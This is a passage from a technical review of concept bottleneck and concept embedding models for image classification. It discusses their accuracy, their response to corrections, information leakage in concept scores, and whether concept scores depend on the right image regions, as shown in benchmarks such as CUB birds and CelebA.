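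RandInt does much less for a standard bottleneck, where the true value enters as a fixed 0 or 1. Training on the label error then has no vector to improve, and only the label predictor can adapt. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added RandInt to the standard models, corrections worked slightly better on birds and worse on CelebA. They suggest that with an incomplete concept set, random replacement trains the label predictor to depend less on any one concept. With a complete set, raising the replacement probability towards 1 would make the process resemble independent training.

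### Accuracy without corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEMs with jointly trained hard, soft and hybrid models and with a network trained without concept labels. They used three synthetic tasks, a bird dataset and CelebA. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | No concepts | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
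| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometric | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Birds | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Concept accuracy was similar for all the models that had concept labels. In their text, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a largest gain over single scores of 45 percentage points, on Dot, and a gain over a network without concepts of 5 points, on CelebA. The figures in their table give gains of 49 and 3.8 points.

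The Dot result makes the vectors look more necessary than they are. The task involves two random arrows in a plane. Each concept records whether one arrow points the same general way as a fixed reference arrow, and the label records whether the two random arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. The concepts don't fully determine the label, but a label predictor given their true values could reach 75% accuracy by checking whether they match, because two arrows in the same half of the plane are less than 90 degrees apart three times out of four. A single linear layer can't make that comparison because it only adds up weighted inputs. About half the gap between 48% and 97% therefore reflects the linear label predictor rather than missing information.

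XOR isolates this effect. Its label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present, so the two concepts are a complete set, and yet the hard and soft models did hardly better than guessing. (In the trigonometric task, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers and the label is the sign of the sum of two of them.)

De Santis and colleagues later tested bottleneck models with a two-layer label predictor, which can make such comparisons, and their results support this reading. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts, a standard model with a linear label predictor reached 44.2%. The second layer raised this to 68.6%, close to the CEM's 69.8%. But vectors make a large difference when the concepts leave out much of what determines the label. On the study's own version of CelebA, with seven concepts and a label that depends on three other attributes,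 the second layer raised the result only from 49.8% to 51.0%, while the CEM reached 64.5%.

The lead over a network without concepts also depends on the task. In CelebA, the six concepts are among the eight attributes that define the class, so the concept labels directly help a model predict the class. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained the models again on six tasks and found an even larger lead on CelebA, with 34.9% for the CEM and 25.4% for the network without concepts. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of vehicles and animals with concepts supplied by a software pipeline, the CEM was slightly behind, at 80.1% against 80.8%.

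The CEM is not consistently more accurate than the hybrid model. The two were nearly equal on CelebA in 2022, and in the 2025 comparison the hybrid was slightly ahead, at 35.4%. On the bird photographs with a quarter of the concepts, the hybrid reached 77.2% and the CEM 76.8%. The main reason to prefer the CEM is therefore how it responds to corrections.

### Accuracy after correct corrections

To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had an oracle correct concepts in random order, one group at a time for birds. The CEM's accuracy rose steadily on both birds and CelebA. The hybrid model barely improved and soon fell behind even the models that use a single score per concept. Adding RandInt to the hybrid did not close the gap.

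The number of units each correction changes helps to explain this. On CelebA, both models have 96 units, but correcting one concept changes one unit in the hybrid and 16 in the CEM. Correcting all six concepts leaves no unit in the CEM with a blend based on a wrong probability.

According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, the CEM responds better to corrections than standard bottleneck models do. The advantage is clearest on CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete. Sequential and independent models improved only mildly with corrections there, and the CEM finished far ahead. On birds, where the species-level concepts are complete, an appendix reports that independently trained soft models tended to respond better than the CEM to correct values. An independent label predictor needs only the true concepts when the set is complete. A user with a complete list of concepts and reliable corrections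 may therefore be better off with the simpler model.

### The concept alignment score

Concept accuracy evaluates only the probability p̂, but the label predictor uses the vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore proposed the concept alignment score (CAS) to measure how well the whole representation matches its concept.

For each concept, they sort the test images into clusters with similar representations. They then check whether each cluster contains only images with the concept or only images without it. If C is the true concept value and Π is the cluster an image belongs to, the homogeneity of the clusters is

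1 − H(C | Π) / H(C)

Homogeneity is 1 if the cluster determines the concept value and 0 if the cluster gives no information about it. The CAS is the average homogeneity over all concepts and over many numbers of clusters, from two up to roughly the number of test images.

A representation can score perfectly on this measure and still contain a great deal besides its concept. Take four species in equal numbers, of which A and B have black wings and C and D do not. One representation of "black wings" is a single number, 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. Another is a pair of numbers that also identifies the species:

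| Species | Black wings | Single number | Pair of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | 1 | (10, 0) |
| B | Present | 1 | (10, 1) |
| C | Absent | 0 | (0, 0) |
| D | Absent | 0 | (0, 1) |

With two clusters, the pairs divide into A and B on one side and C and D on the other, because the first number accounts for nearly all the distance between them. With four clusters, each species gets its own. No cluster ever mixes birds with and without black wings, so the pairs score 1, just like the single numbers. (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw subgroups by species in their own plots of concept embeddings.)

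Extra content lowers the homogeneity score only if it separates the embeddings more than the concept does. If the scales of the two numbers in each pair were swapped, A would be (1, 0), B would be (1, 10), C would be (0, 0) and D would be (0, 10). Two clusters would then group A with C and B with D, giving a score of 0. With four clusters, the score would return to 1.

The published scores show the same limitation. On birds, the network without concept labels scored 82.1 out of 100, above the hard model (81.2) and the soft model (80.8) but below the CEM (86.1). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many bird concepts occur only in particular species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept. On CelebA, where the concepts are balanced, the network without concept labels scored lowest, at 71.7, and the CEM scored highest, at 79.5.

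Even 71.7 is high for a network trained without concept labels, probably partly because of the averaging. As the number of clusters approaches the number of images, most clusters contain a single image and can't be mixed, so homogeneity approaches 1 for any representation, including random numbers.

The comparison with hybrid models also has a problem, because a hybrid has no vector for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead combined the concept's one labelled unit with all the unlabelled units, which for birds puts one relevant number alongside 1,680 shared ones. The hybrid's low score on Dot, 72.7 against the CEM's 96.0, shows that the combined list is poorly aligned with the concept, but it doesn't show that the labelled unit alone is poorly aligned.

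A measure that accounts for the spread within each group ranks the models differently. De Santis and colleagues divided each concept's representations into "present" and "absent" groups and compared the distances within each group with the distances between the groups. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and well separated. On their CelebA task, a standard bottleneck model scored 0.73 and the CEM scored 0.32. Some of this difference is expected, because 16 numbers can vary in more ways than one number can, but the measure does reveal variation that the CAS can fail to detect.

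### Successors

Later models kept the two vectors and changed how the network learns them, how much they depend on the image, or how they relate to other concepts.

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues changed how the model is trained. RandInt gives every concept the same chance of correction and penalizes a wrong label equally however many concepts have been corrected. Their intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) adds a component that learns which concept to correct next by imitating an oracle that is given the right label. The oracle picks the concept whose correction would most raise that label's probability. During training, the component selects up to six corrections in a row, and the label error after T corrections counts 1.1ᵀ times as much as the error before them, or about 1.8 times as much after six.

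Before any corrections, IntCEM was slightly less accurate than the CEM on birds (78.0% against 79.0% at its best setting) and up to seven points more accurate on CelebA. After random corrections, it was more accurate on all five tasks. After many corrections, IntCEM with concepts corrected at random outperformed a CEM with every correction chosen by the oracle. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also detected more leakage in IntCEM's vectors than in the CEM's, and suggested that this might be a healthy by-product of richer representations.

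Corrections to a CEM help much less on images unlike those in training, so two models from 2025 limit how much the vectors depend on the image. One of them, V-CEM, learns two fixed vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and uses the same pair for every image. A training penalty pulls the image-specific vectors towards these fixed vectors, and a correction inserts the fixed vector. V-CEM behaves like a CEM when the penalty is zero and like a standard bottleneck model when it is large. At the penalty De Santis and colleagues chose, V-CEM matched the CEM's accuracy on CelebA and exceeded it by about three percentage points on a digit-addition task. Their only test on unfamiliar images used images with added random noise.

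MixCEM, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2025, also learns fixed vectors but keeps an image-specific part after a correction. It builds the vector for "present" as

fixed vector + (1 − H(p̂)) × image-specific part

and the vector for "absent" in the same way. H(p̂) is the entropy of the predicted concept in bits. At p̂ = 0.5 the entropy is 1, so the image-specific part disappears. At p̂ = 0.1 about 53% of it remains, and at p̂ = 0.99 about 92%. The reasoning is that concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so uncertainty can serve as a warning that the image-specific part is unreliable. Training also includes a penalty for label errors that the model makes with the fixed vectors and true concepts alone. MixCEM was about as accurate as the CEM on birds and CelebA before corrections, and matched or exceeded IntCEM after them, without the slow simulated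 runs of corrections.

A third group of successors deals with relations between concepts, which a CEM treats as independent. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) searched the vectors of a trained CEM for finer concepts that had no labels, such as "contains onions" within "contains vegetables". Their model, HiCEM, then builds the vector for "contains vegetables" as a blend of vectors for the finer concepts. HiCEM's accuracy was close to the CEM's on most tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, HiCEM reached 78%, the CEM 79% and a network without concepts 77%.

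A user of HiCEM can correct the finer concepts too, and marking onions as present also marks vegetables as present. However, this correction sets the other finer concepts under "present" to zero, so it would mark carrots as absent even if the dish contains both. *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the design to hierarchies with more than two levels.

Park models relations between concepts through hidden classes, each a typical combination of concepts. In an invented example, a bird has a 0.3 probability of belonging to a "dark head" class and a 0.7 probability of belonging to a "pale head" class. In the "dark head" class, 90% of birds have a black crown and 80% have a black throat, while in the "pale head" class 10% have a black crown and 10% have a black throat. The initial probability of a black throat is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If a person confirms a black crown, Bayes' rule raises the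 probability of the "dark head" class to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, and that of a black throat to about 0.66. Park designed this method for models with hard concepts, but found that it also makes corrections to CEMs more effective.

The original CEM is still a standard baseline. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) keeps the 2022 settings of 16 numbers per vector and a RandInt probability of 0.25, and calls the CEM a "highly leaky baseline". *CDE* (2025) extends the two-vector design beyond image classification to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Other researchers have gone back to single scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information about the image these scores can carry, and notes that CEMs have no such limit and need extra measures such as RandInt for corrections to work well.

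*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the hybrid model because its side channel is separate from its concept scores and therefore easier to analyse. The paper adds two terms to the training loss. One penalizes label errors that remain when all the concepts are correct, and the other penalizes any increase in error as a person corrects concepts one by one. Together, the two terms substantially reduced the number of corrections that made predictions worse, without a notable loss of accuracy. The hybrid's poor response to corrections in 2022 may therefore have been partly due to its training.

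## Do concept scores carry more than the concepts they are named after?

A concept embedding can encode more than its concept because it consists of several numbers, but even a single score can do this. Suppose one black-winged species tends to score near 0.71 for "black wings" and another near 0.93. A user reads both scores as "yes", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart.

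Leakage is information in a concept representation beyond what the true concept label contains. Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the final label (concepts-task leakage) from leakage about other concepts (interconcept leakage). In one of their synthetic examples, the final label is 1 whenever at least one of two concepts is present. A jointly trained soft model with λ = 1 predicted the concepts about as accurately as a hard model, but its scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the final label. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of these scores looked more like the final label's than the concept's.

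### Distance from the boundary

An encoder in effect scores a concept by drawing a boundary between images that have it and images that don't. The logit grows in size with an image's distance from the boundary, and the sigmoid keeps logits in the same order when it turns them into soft scores. A soft score therefore reflects how far an image lies from the boundary, so it also carries information about any property of the image that varies with this distance.

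*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points on a plane instead of images. The table shows the scores the encoder would give if it used the vertical coordinate as its logit.

| Centre of cluster | Concept | Label | Soft score at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
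| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The true concept doesn't help predict the label, because each concept value occurs equally often with both labels. Soft scores carry more information about the label because the four clusters occupy different parts of the score's range. Lockhart and colleagues used a label predictor that finds the three training points with the most similar scores and takes their majority label. It was right 49.5% of the time with hard values and 85.6% of the time with soft scores. A linear label predictor can only divide the range at one point, so it would get at most three of the four clusters right.

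The encoder in this example needs no knowledge of the label. It fails to discard information, and the concept loss does not penalize that. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a direct test on two sets of synthetic and laboratory images. In each set, one property, such as the orientation of the scene, was neither a concept nor relevant to the label. The scores of a standard bottleneck model still removed 7% of the uncertainty about this property in one set and 21% in the other, beyond what the true concepts removed. The figures for a network without concepts were 11% and 43%, so concept training discarded only some of the irrelevant information.

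### One concept, almost the whole grade

Joint training encourages leakage beyond this passive kind, because the encoder can lower the label error by putting useful information into the scores. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured the effect on the knee x-rays. They trained a separate model for each of the ten clinical concepts, with only that concept in the bottleneck. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the concept's true value. A score that contained only its concept should predict the grade no better than the true value does. The table gives the RMSE (lower is better), with averages taken over the ten one-concept models.

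| Input to the label predictor | One concept: range | One concept: average | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Removing nine of its ten concepts hardly hurt the joint model. With only the last concept in the list, its error was 0.44, whereas the lowest error achievable from that concept's true value was 0.80. The single unit must have encoded something close to the model's own estimate of the grade. These models used λ = 1, which Koh and colleagues chose for the knee data because it kept concept accuracy high, so too little weight on the concept loss is not an obvious explanation.

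Margeloiu and colleagues found the sequential and independent models similar to the true concept and explained that their encoders have no incentive to learn the label. They suggested that independent training may be the only scheme that meets the original aims of the design. (They also doubted that the scores depend on the right part of the image, which is the subject of the next section.)

However, their own figures contain a small sign of leakage in sequential training. The error with sequential training was below that of the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the tenth. The largest difference was 0.09, and the standard deviations across training runs were all below 0.01. One possible and fairly harmless reason is that radiologists record each knee concept in a few steps, while the encoder's output can fall between steps and so express a finer degree of severity. This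 still counts as leakage under the definition above, because the true label doesn't contain the finer degree.

On the bird photographs, Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each concept contributed to the predicted species. Their reference was a label predictor given the true concepts, and they measured agreement with it by R², where 1 is a perfect match. The sequential model scored 0.47 and the joint model 0.24. A user who inspects the joint model to learn which features identify a species would get a rather different answer than from the reference predictor.

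### Leakage when the encoder never sees the label

Concept scores can carry extra information even with sequential training, which removes the incentive to put it there. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a sequential model with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to predict whether a digit is odd or even, and removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every remaining image, so their true values contained no information about the answer. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a label predictor using those values would be right 50% of the time, but the model's label predictor, which used the learned concept scores, was right 69% of the time.

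Mahinpei and colleagues traced the extra accuracy to the overall layout of the data. They computed the first principal component of the images, the direction in which the images vary most. A digit's position along this direction was enough to predict whether it was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept scores partly encoded this position, which had a correlation of −0.72 with the score for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the score for "is a 5".

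The 69% is good evidence that information gets through, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much gets through in an ordinary model. The encoder never saw an example of either concept in training, so the right answer was always "absent" and training did not teach it to score resemblance to a 4 or a 5.

Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the concepts, both with and without those digits in the data. Without 3s and 4s, accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with thresholded scores, much like the original result. With all ten digits present, soft scores gave 64.2% and thresholded scores 59.6%. The true concepts allow about 60% accuracy with all ten digits, because they determine parity only for 3s and 4s, roughly a fifth of the digits, and parity must be guessed for the rest. Leakage added about 17 percentage points when the encoder had no examples of 3s and 4s to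 learn from, and fewer than five when it did.

Leakage can be large even when the encoder has learned its concepts. In a second example, Mahinpei and colleagues used points with two features, each belonging to exactly one of three concepts. The boundary between the two labels cuts across the concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model's encoder identified the correct concept 87% of the time, and the model predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. When they plotted the concept scores, the original layout of the points was still recognizable.

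That model passed unbounded scores to the label predictor. Adding a sigmoid at the end of the encoder lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, because the sigmoid crowds extreme scores together and makes the differences between them harder for the label predictor to learn. So a choice unrelated to the concepts changed how well they appeared to predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of such a model is not evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task. For example, a predicted "increase in tremors" may be a good guide to Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not.

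Sequential training rules out the large effect that Margeloiu and colleagues found in joint models, but it doesn't rule out passive leakage. Some researchers still treat it as safe. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls it a "zero-leakage protocol" because the label error can't reach the encoder.

### A missing concept and a spare node

Real concept sets usually leave something out, and Mahinpei and colleagues studied how a joint model behaves when concepts are missing. They drew three independent random numbers for each data point and defined three concepts, each true when its corresponding number is positive. The label is 1 if at least two of the three numbers are positive. The model receives only seven quantities calculated from these numbers.

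Suppose the model has labels for only the first two concepts. If both are present, the label is 1, and if both are absent, it is 0. If they differ, the label depends on the third concept, and the model has to guess. If we pair a data point labelled 1 with one labelled 0, the model has to guess on both a quarter of the time, and each such pair counts half towards the AUC. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is therefore 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875, which is what Mahinpei and colleagues measured for a network that received them. The best possible accuracy is 75%, which they also measured, although their appendix gives it as about 83%. The joint model with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999.

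The information about the third concept had to come through the bottleneck's two nodes, each named after a concept. To locate it, Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well each node alone predicts each concept. The true concepts are independent, so a node that carried information only about its own concept would score 0.5 on the others.

| Concept labels in training | First node's AUC for the third concept | Second node's AUC for the third concept |
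|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| First two only | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| First two only, with a spare node | 0.68 | 0.69 |

With all three concept labels, the concept set was complete, but every node still leaked information about the concepts it was not named after, predicting them with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67. This would be expected if joint training pulls each score slightly towards the task label, since that label is related to all three concepts.

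Mahinpei and colleagues report that the unlabelled spare node in the small hybrid model (last row) did not consistently capture the missing information, so it can't be relied on to keep that information out of the named nodes. The spare node predicted the third concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs.

If the ± is a standard deviation, the spare node probably learned the third concept in many runs, despite its average AUC of 0.4. A spread that wide around 0.4 requires many runs near 0 or near 1. An unlabelled node can point in either direction, and an AUC near 0 means that its score ranks the images in exactly the wrong order. A label predictor can use such a score just as well by giving it a negative weight. With the spare node, the named nodes also leaked less about the missing concept, falling from about 0.75 to just under 0.70. This was still slightly above the level of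 the model with all three labels, so some leakage remained.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a sign that a concept set needs work. In an invented example, shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is grapefruit" and "is apple" don't help predict whether a fruit will sell, because about half of each kind does. Soft scores might predict sales anyway, and the difference in accuracy between soft and hard scores would prompt an expert to look for better concepts, such as "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple", which would predict sales perfectly.

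### Uncorrelated is not independent

Another idea is to force the scores apart. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, introduced a module that replaces one normalization layer of an ordinary image network. For an image with activations z at that layer, the module computes

z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over the images, and W is a matrix that whitens the activations, which means the resulting values each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. Rotating whitened data leaves it whitened, so the method can choose the rotation Q that gives example images of each concept the highest average value on that concept's axis. The remaining axes have no assigned concept, but the network still uses them.

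Chen and colleagues found that networks with this module were about as accurate as the originals. Their evidence that each axis represents only its concept included low correlation between axes and a high AUC for each concept on its own axis.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a network to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" without an axis. Most runs failed to reach a high AUC for both concepts, so they examined one that passed all the checks. They then trained a separate network to predict a concept from the output on a single axis. It predicted any of the three concepts from any axis with over 95% accuracy. (Always answering "absent" would give about 83%.)

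One reason is that zero correlation rules out only linear relationships. Let s be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let t = s². The correlation between s and t is zero, because t is the same at s = −1 and s = 1. But s determines t completely, so their mutual information is the whole entropy of t, about 0.92 bits, and a neural network can easily learn to compute t from s.

The other reason is that an axis in an image network is a map with a value for each region of the image. The purity checks reduce this map to one number, so the rest of the map can contain anything. The 95% figure probably reflects this more than the first reason, since the separate network read the full maps. That figure also overstates what the digit classifier itself could use. Only pooling and one linear layer follow its whitened layer, so the classifier reduces each map to a single average before it affects the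 label. Whitening an earlier layer, which Chen and colleagues also propose, would make the problem more serious.

### Random concepts and the case of hard values

Mahinpei and colleagues doubted that passing on only 0 or 1 would stop all leakage, even though the leakage described so far depends on small differences between scores. Their doubt came from an experiment with meaningless concepts. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and divided them by random planes in the space of pixel values. Each plane defined a concept, present for images on one side and absent for those on the other. One label predictor received these random labels as hard concepts, and another received the probabilities from an encoder trained to predict them. Both had to distinguish odd digits from even ones.

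| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The results in the soft column confirm that the encoder can pass on information about the image through meaningless concepts. With 100 of them, accuracy approached the 99% that a network achieved from the pixels.

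The hard column is more difficult to interpret, partly because the concepts were less arbitrary than they sound. The random pixel weights all lay between 0 and 1, so each concept mostly recorded whether an image contained more than a certain amount of ink. The even digits in this selection, 0 and 6, usually take more ink than 1 and 7. Each concept gives only a yes or a no, but a set of them with different cut-offs measures the amount of ink quite finely.

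Researchers disagree about whether hard models leak. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as proof that they do. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also interprets the result as leakage, but weaker than with soft concepts. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard, independently trained models by definition can't leak.

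The experiment with random concepts shows that many yes-or-no answers can together reveal things about an image that none of their names suggest. This isn't leakage, which is defined as information beyond the true concept label, because the hard concepts here were the true labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that thresholded scores contain anything the true answers lack.

Park ran a test that separates the two possibilities. Shuffling the concept labels among the training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, leaves labels that have nothing to do with the images. Two hard models trained on them fell to 1% accuracy, which is guessing. A model with continuous scores kept about 65%, as much as it reached with the correct concept values. (That model learns from another network's similarity scores instead of yes-or-no labels, so it differs from the hard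 models in more than one way.)

Hard predictions can still leak information through their mistakes. Suppose an encoder wrongly predicts black wings mainly for birds of one species that lives in shady forests. The error contains information about the species that the true concept label doesn't. A label predictor trained sequentially or jointly can learn to exploit this information, but one trained independently can't.

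The bird data suggest that this happens on a considerable scale. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint model on crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs, converted its 112 concept predictions to zeros and ones, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from them. This classifier was 52% accurate, compared with 57% for the continuous scores and 37.5% for the best classifier that used the crowdworkers' labels. Some of the gain over 37.5% may only mean that the model's predictions are less noisy than one worker's judgment. But thresholding removed only five of the roughly 20 percentage points by which the continuous scores outperformed the labels.

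## Does a concept score depend on the right part of the image?

A concept score can be correct on every test image and still come from the wrong part of the image. If birds with white tails usually have white bellies too, an encoder can score "white tail" from the belly. The score will then match the label even when the tail is out of view.

This problem is separate from leakage, which concerns how much information a score contains. A score for "white tail" could match the true label exactly, without leaking anything, and still depend entirely on the belly. A score that depends only on the tail still leaks if it also reflects shades of white that differ between species.

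*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the concept. An encoder respects locality if each score depends only on its concept's local region. If a concept's local region is the whole image, any encoder respects locality for that concept.

Whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image matters when people correct the score. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, if the score for "curved beak" follows the species rather than the beak, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of the species. A person who looks at the beak and changes the score may then affect the prediction in ways that have little to do with beaks.

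### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence a score. Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for joint and independent models trained on CUB, using photographs for which both models predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg.

Independent training did not help, although the same researchers had favoured it after their experiment with one-concept models. An independent model's encoder never receives the species label, so label errors can't explain its misplaced maps.

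Margeloiu and colleagues showed only a handful of saliency maps, and they suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. A map that misses the leg could therefore result from the saliency method rather than the model.

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem on a larger scale, using the positions of 15 body parts that CUB records for each photograph. They cropped each photograph to the bird, drew a 90 by 90 pixel box around the peak of a concept's saliency map, and checked whether the box contained the right body part. For standard bottleneck models, it did only 12% to 26% of the time, depending on which of eight image networks they used.

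These figures still rely on saliency maps, but Huang and colleagues also give an example that doesn't. A model gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4% for one bird, and 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the picture.

### Changing the rest of the image

Raman and colleagues made this kind of test systematic, with three measures of how a score responds to changes in the image. Write gⱼ(x) for the score of concept j on image x. The harshest measure is the largest change that any alteration outside the local region can cause:

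max over x′ of |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, where x′ matches x inside the local region of concept j

Raman and colleagues call the average of this quantity over concepts "locality leakage", although it isn't leakage in the sense used so far. Their second measure, locality intervention, uses the same difference but requires x′ to be another image from the dataset with the same true value for concept j. The third, locality masking, compares how much a concept's score changes when a black patch covers its own region and when the patch covers an unrelated concept's region.

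The first experiments used synthetic images with up to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The concepts record which shape is at each position. The shapes are independent, so an encoder gains nothing by using one to predict another. Encoders with three to seven layers all reached perfect concept accuracy, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 with seven layers. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on altered images solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

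This test is severe because deep networks are generally vulnerable to alterations designed to change their output. A high value means distant pixels can change a score, but such alterations may never occur in ordinary use.

Masking is closer to ordinary use. Raman and colleagues applied it to CUB and to COCO, a set of everyday scenes, with ten kinds of object as the concepts. The table shows the average change in a concept's score.

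| Dataset and model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes, standard model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On bird images, hiding the relevant part mattered hardly more than hiding an unrelated one. (The paper's text gives a difference of 4.7%, which doesn't match these figures.) In one example, blacking out a bird's tail didn't change the predicted tail colour.

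The masking results don't support Raman and colleagues' suggestion to use CEMs where possible. Their suggestion is based partly on CEMs' lower locality leakage on the synthetic images, 0.72 against 1.00 for a standard model. But on birds, the CEM's scores changed equally little under both masks, and a score that hardly changes when its own part is hidden doesn't depend much on that part.

Purity tests can miss a concept score's dependence on the wrong part of the image. Raman and colleagues computed two purity measures, the oracle and niche impurity scores, for encoders of different depths. Both showed almost no impurity at any depth (0.05–0.10 for the oracle score and 0.41–0.47 for the niche score, where about 0.5 or less is good), while locality leakage varied widely. The two measures compare concept scores with true labels on unaltered images, so they don't show which pixels produced the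 scores.

### Why species-level labels invite the problem

Concept labels indicate whether a concept is present in an image, but not where. An encoder can learn the location only from images in which the concept varies separately from other concepts.

Raman and colleagues proved that when concepts are correlated, an encoder can do well without ever using a concept's own region. Suppose it already knows some other concepts, and s of their values can serve as clues. Each clue occurs with a probability of at least β, and when it occurs, it gives the right value for the new concept with a probability of at least 1 − α. The encoder goes through the clues and answers at the first one that applies. Its error is then at most

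α + (1 − β)ˢ

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, so the encoder is right at least 92% of the time. (The proof multiplies the clues' probabilities as if they were independent, which is rarely true of a bird's features.)

CUB's species-level labels are an extreme case, because the species alone determines every concept label. An encoder that recognises a species by its head can therefore get all the wing and tail labels right, even when those parts are out of view.

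*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of concept labels using 10,000 synthetic images of three playing cards. Each concept was a particular card, and the class label was the poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, for most concepts 70–80% of the positive saliency fell on the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was roughly a third, as expected by chance with three cards.

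In another version, each kind of hand always consisted of the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most saliency maps no longer picked out the right card. The two and four of hearts only appeared together, so the encoder could use either card to predict both. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its map was correct.

The maps highlighted the right card when the training data made it identifiable, which makes the doubts about saliency methods less serious. But results on chest x-rays were mixed, even with separate labels for each image. No concept had much more than 40% of its positive saliency inside the areas that radiologists had outlined, and for some concepts, labels shared by a whole class did better. Software had extracted the training labels from written reports, so label errors may be part of the reason.

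### An audit of the bird benchmark

In their 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues investigated where the accuracy of bottleneck models on CUB comes from. They used BagNets, networks whose features each depend on a small square patch of the image, and varied the patch size. They trained the encoders on species-level concept labels alone, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores.

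| Area behind each feature | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 0.93 | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 0.83 | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.80 | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.74 | 16% |

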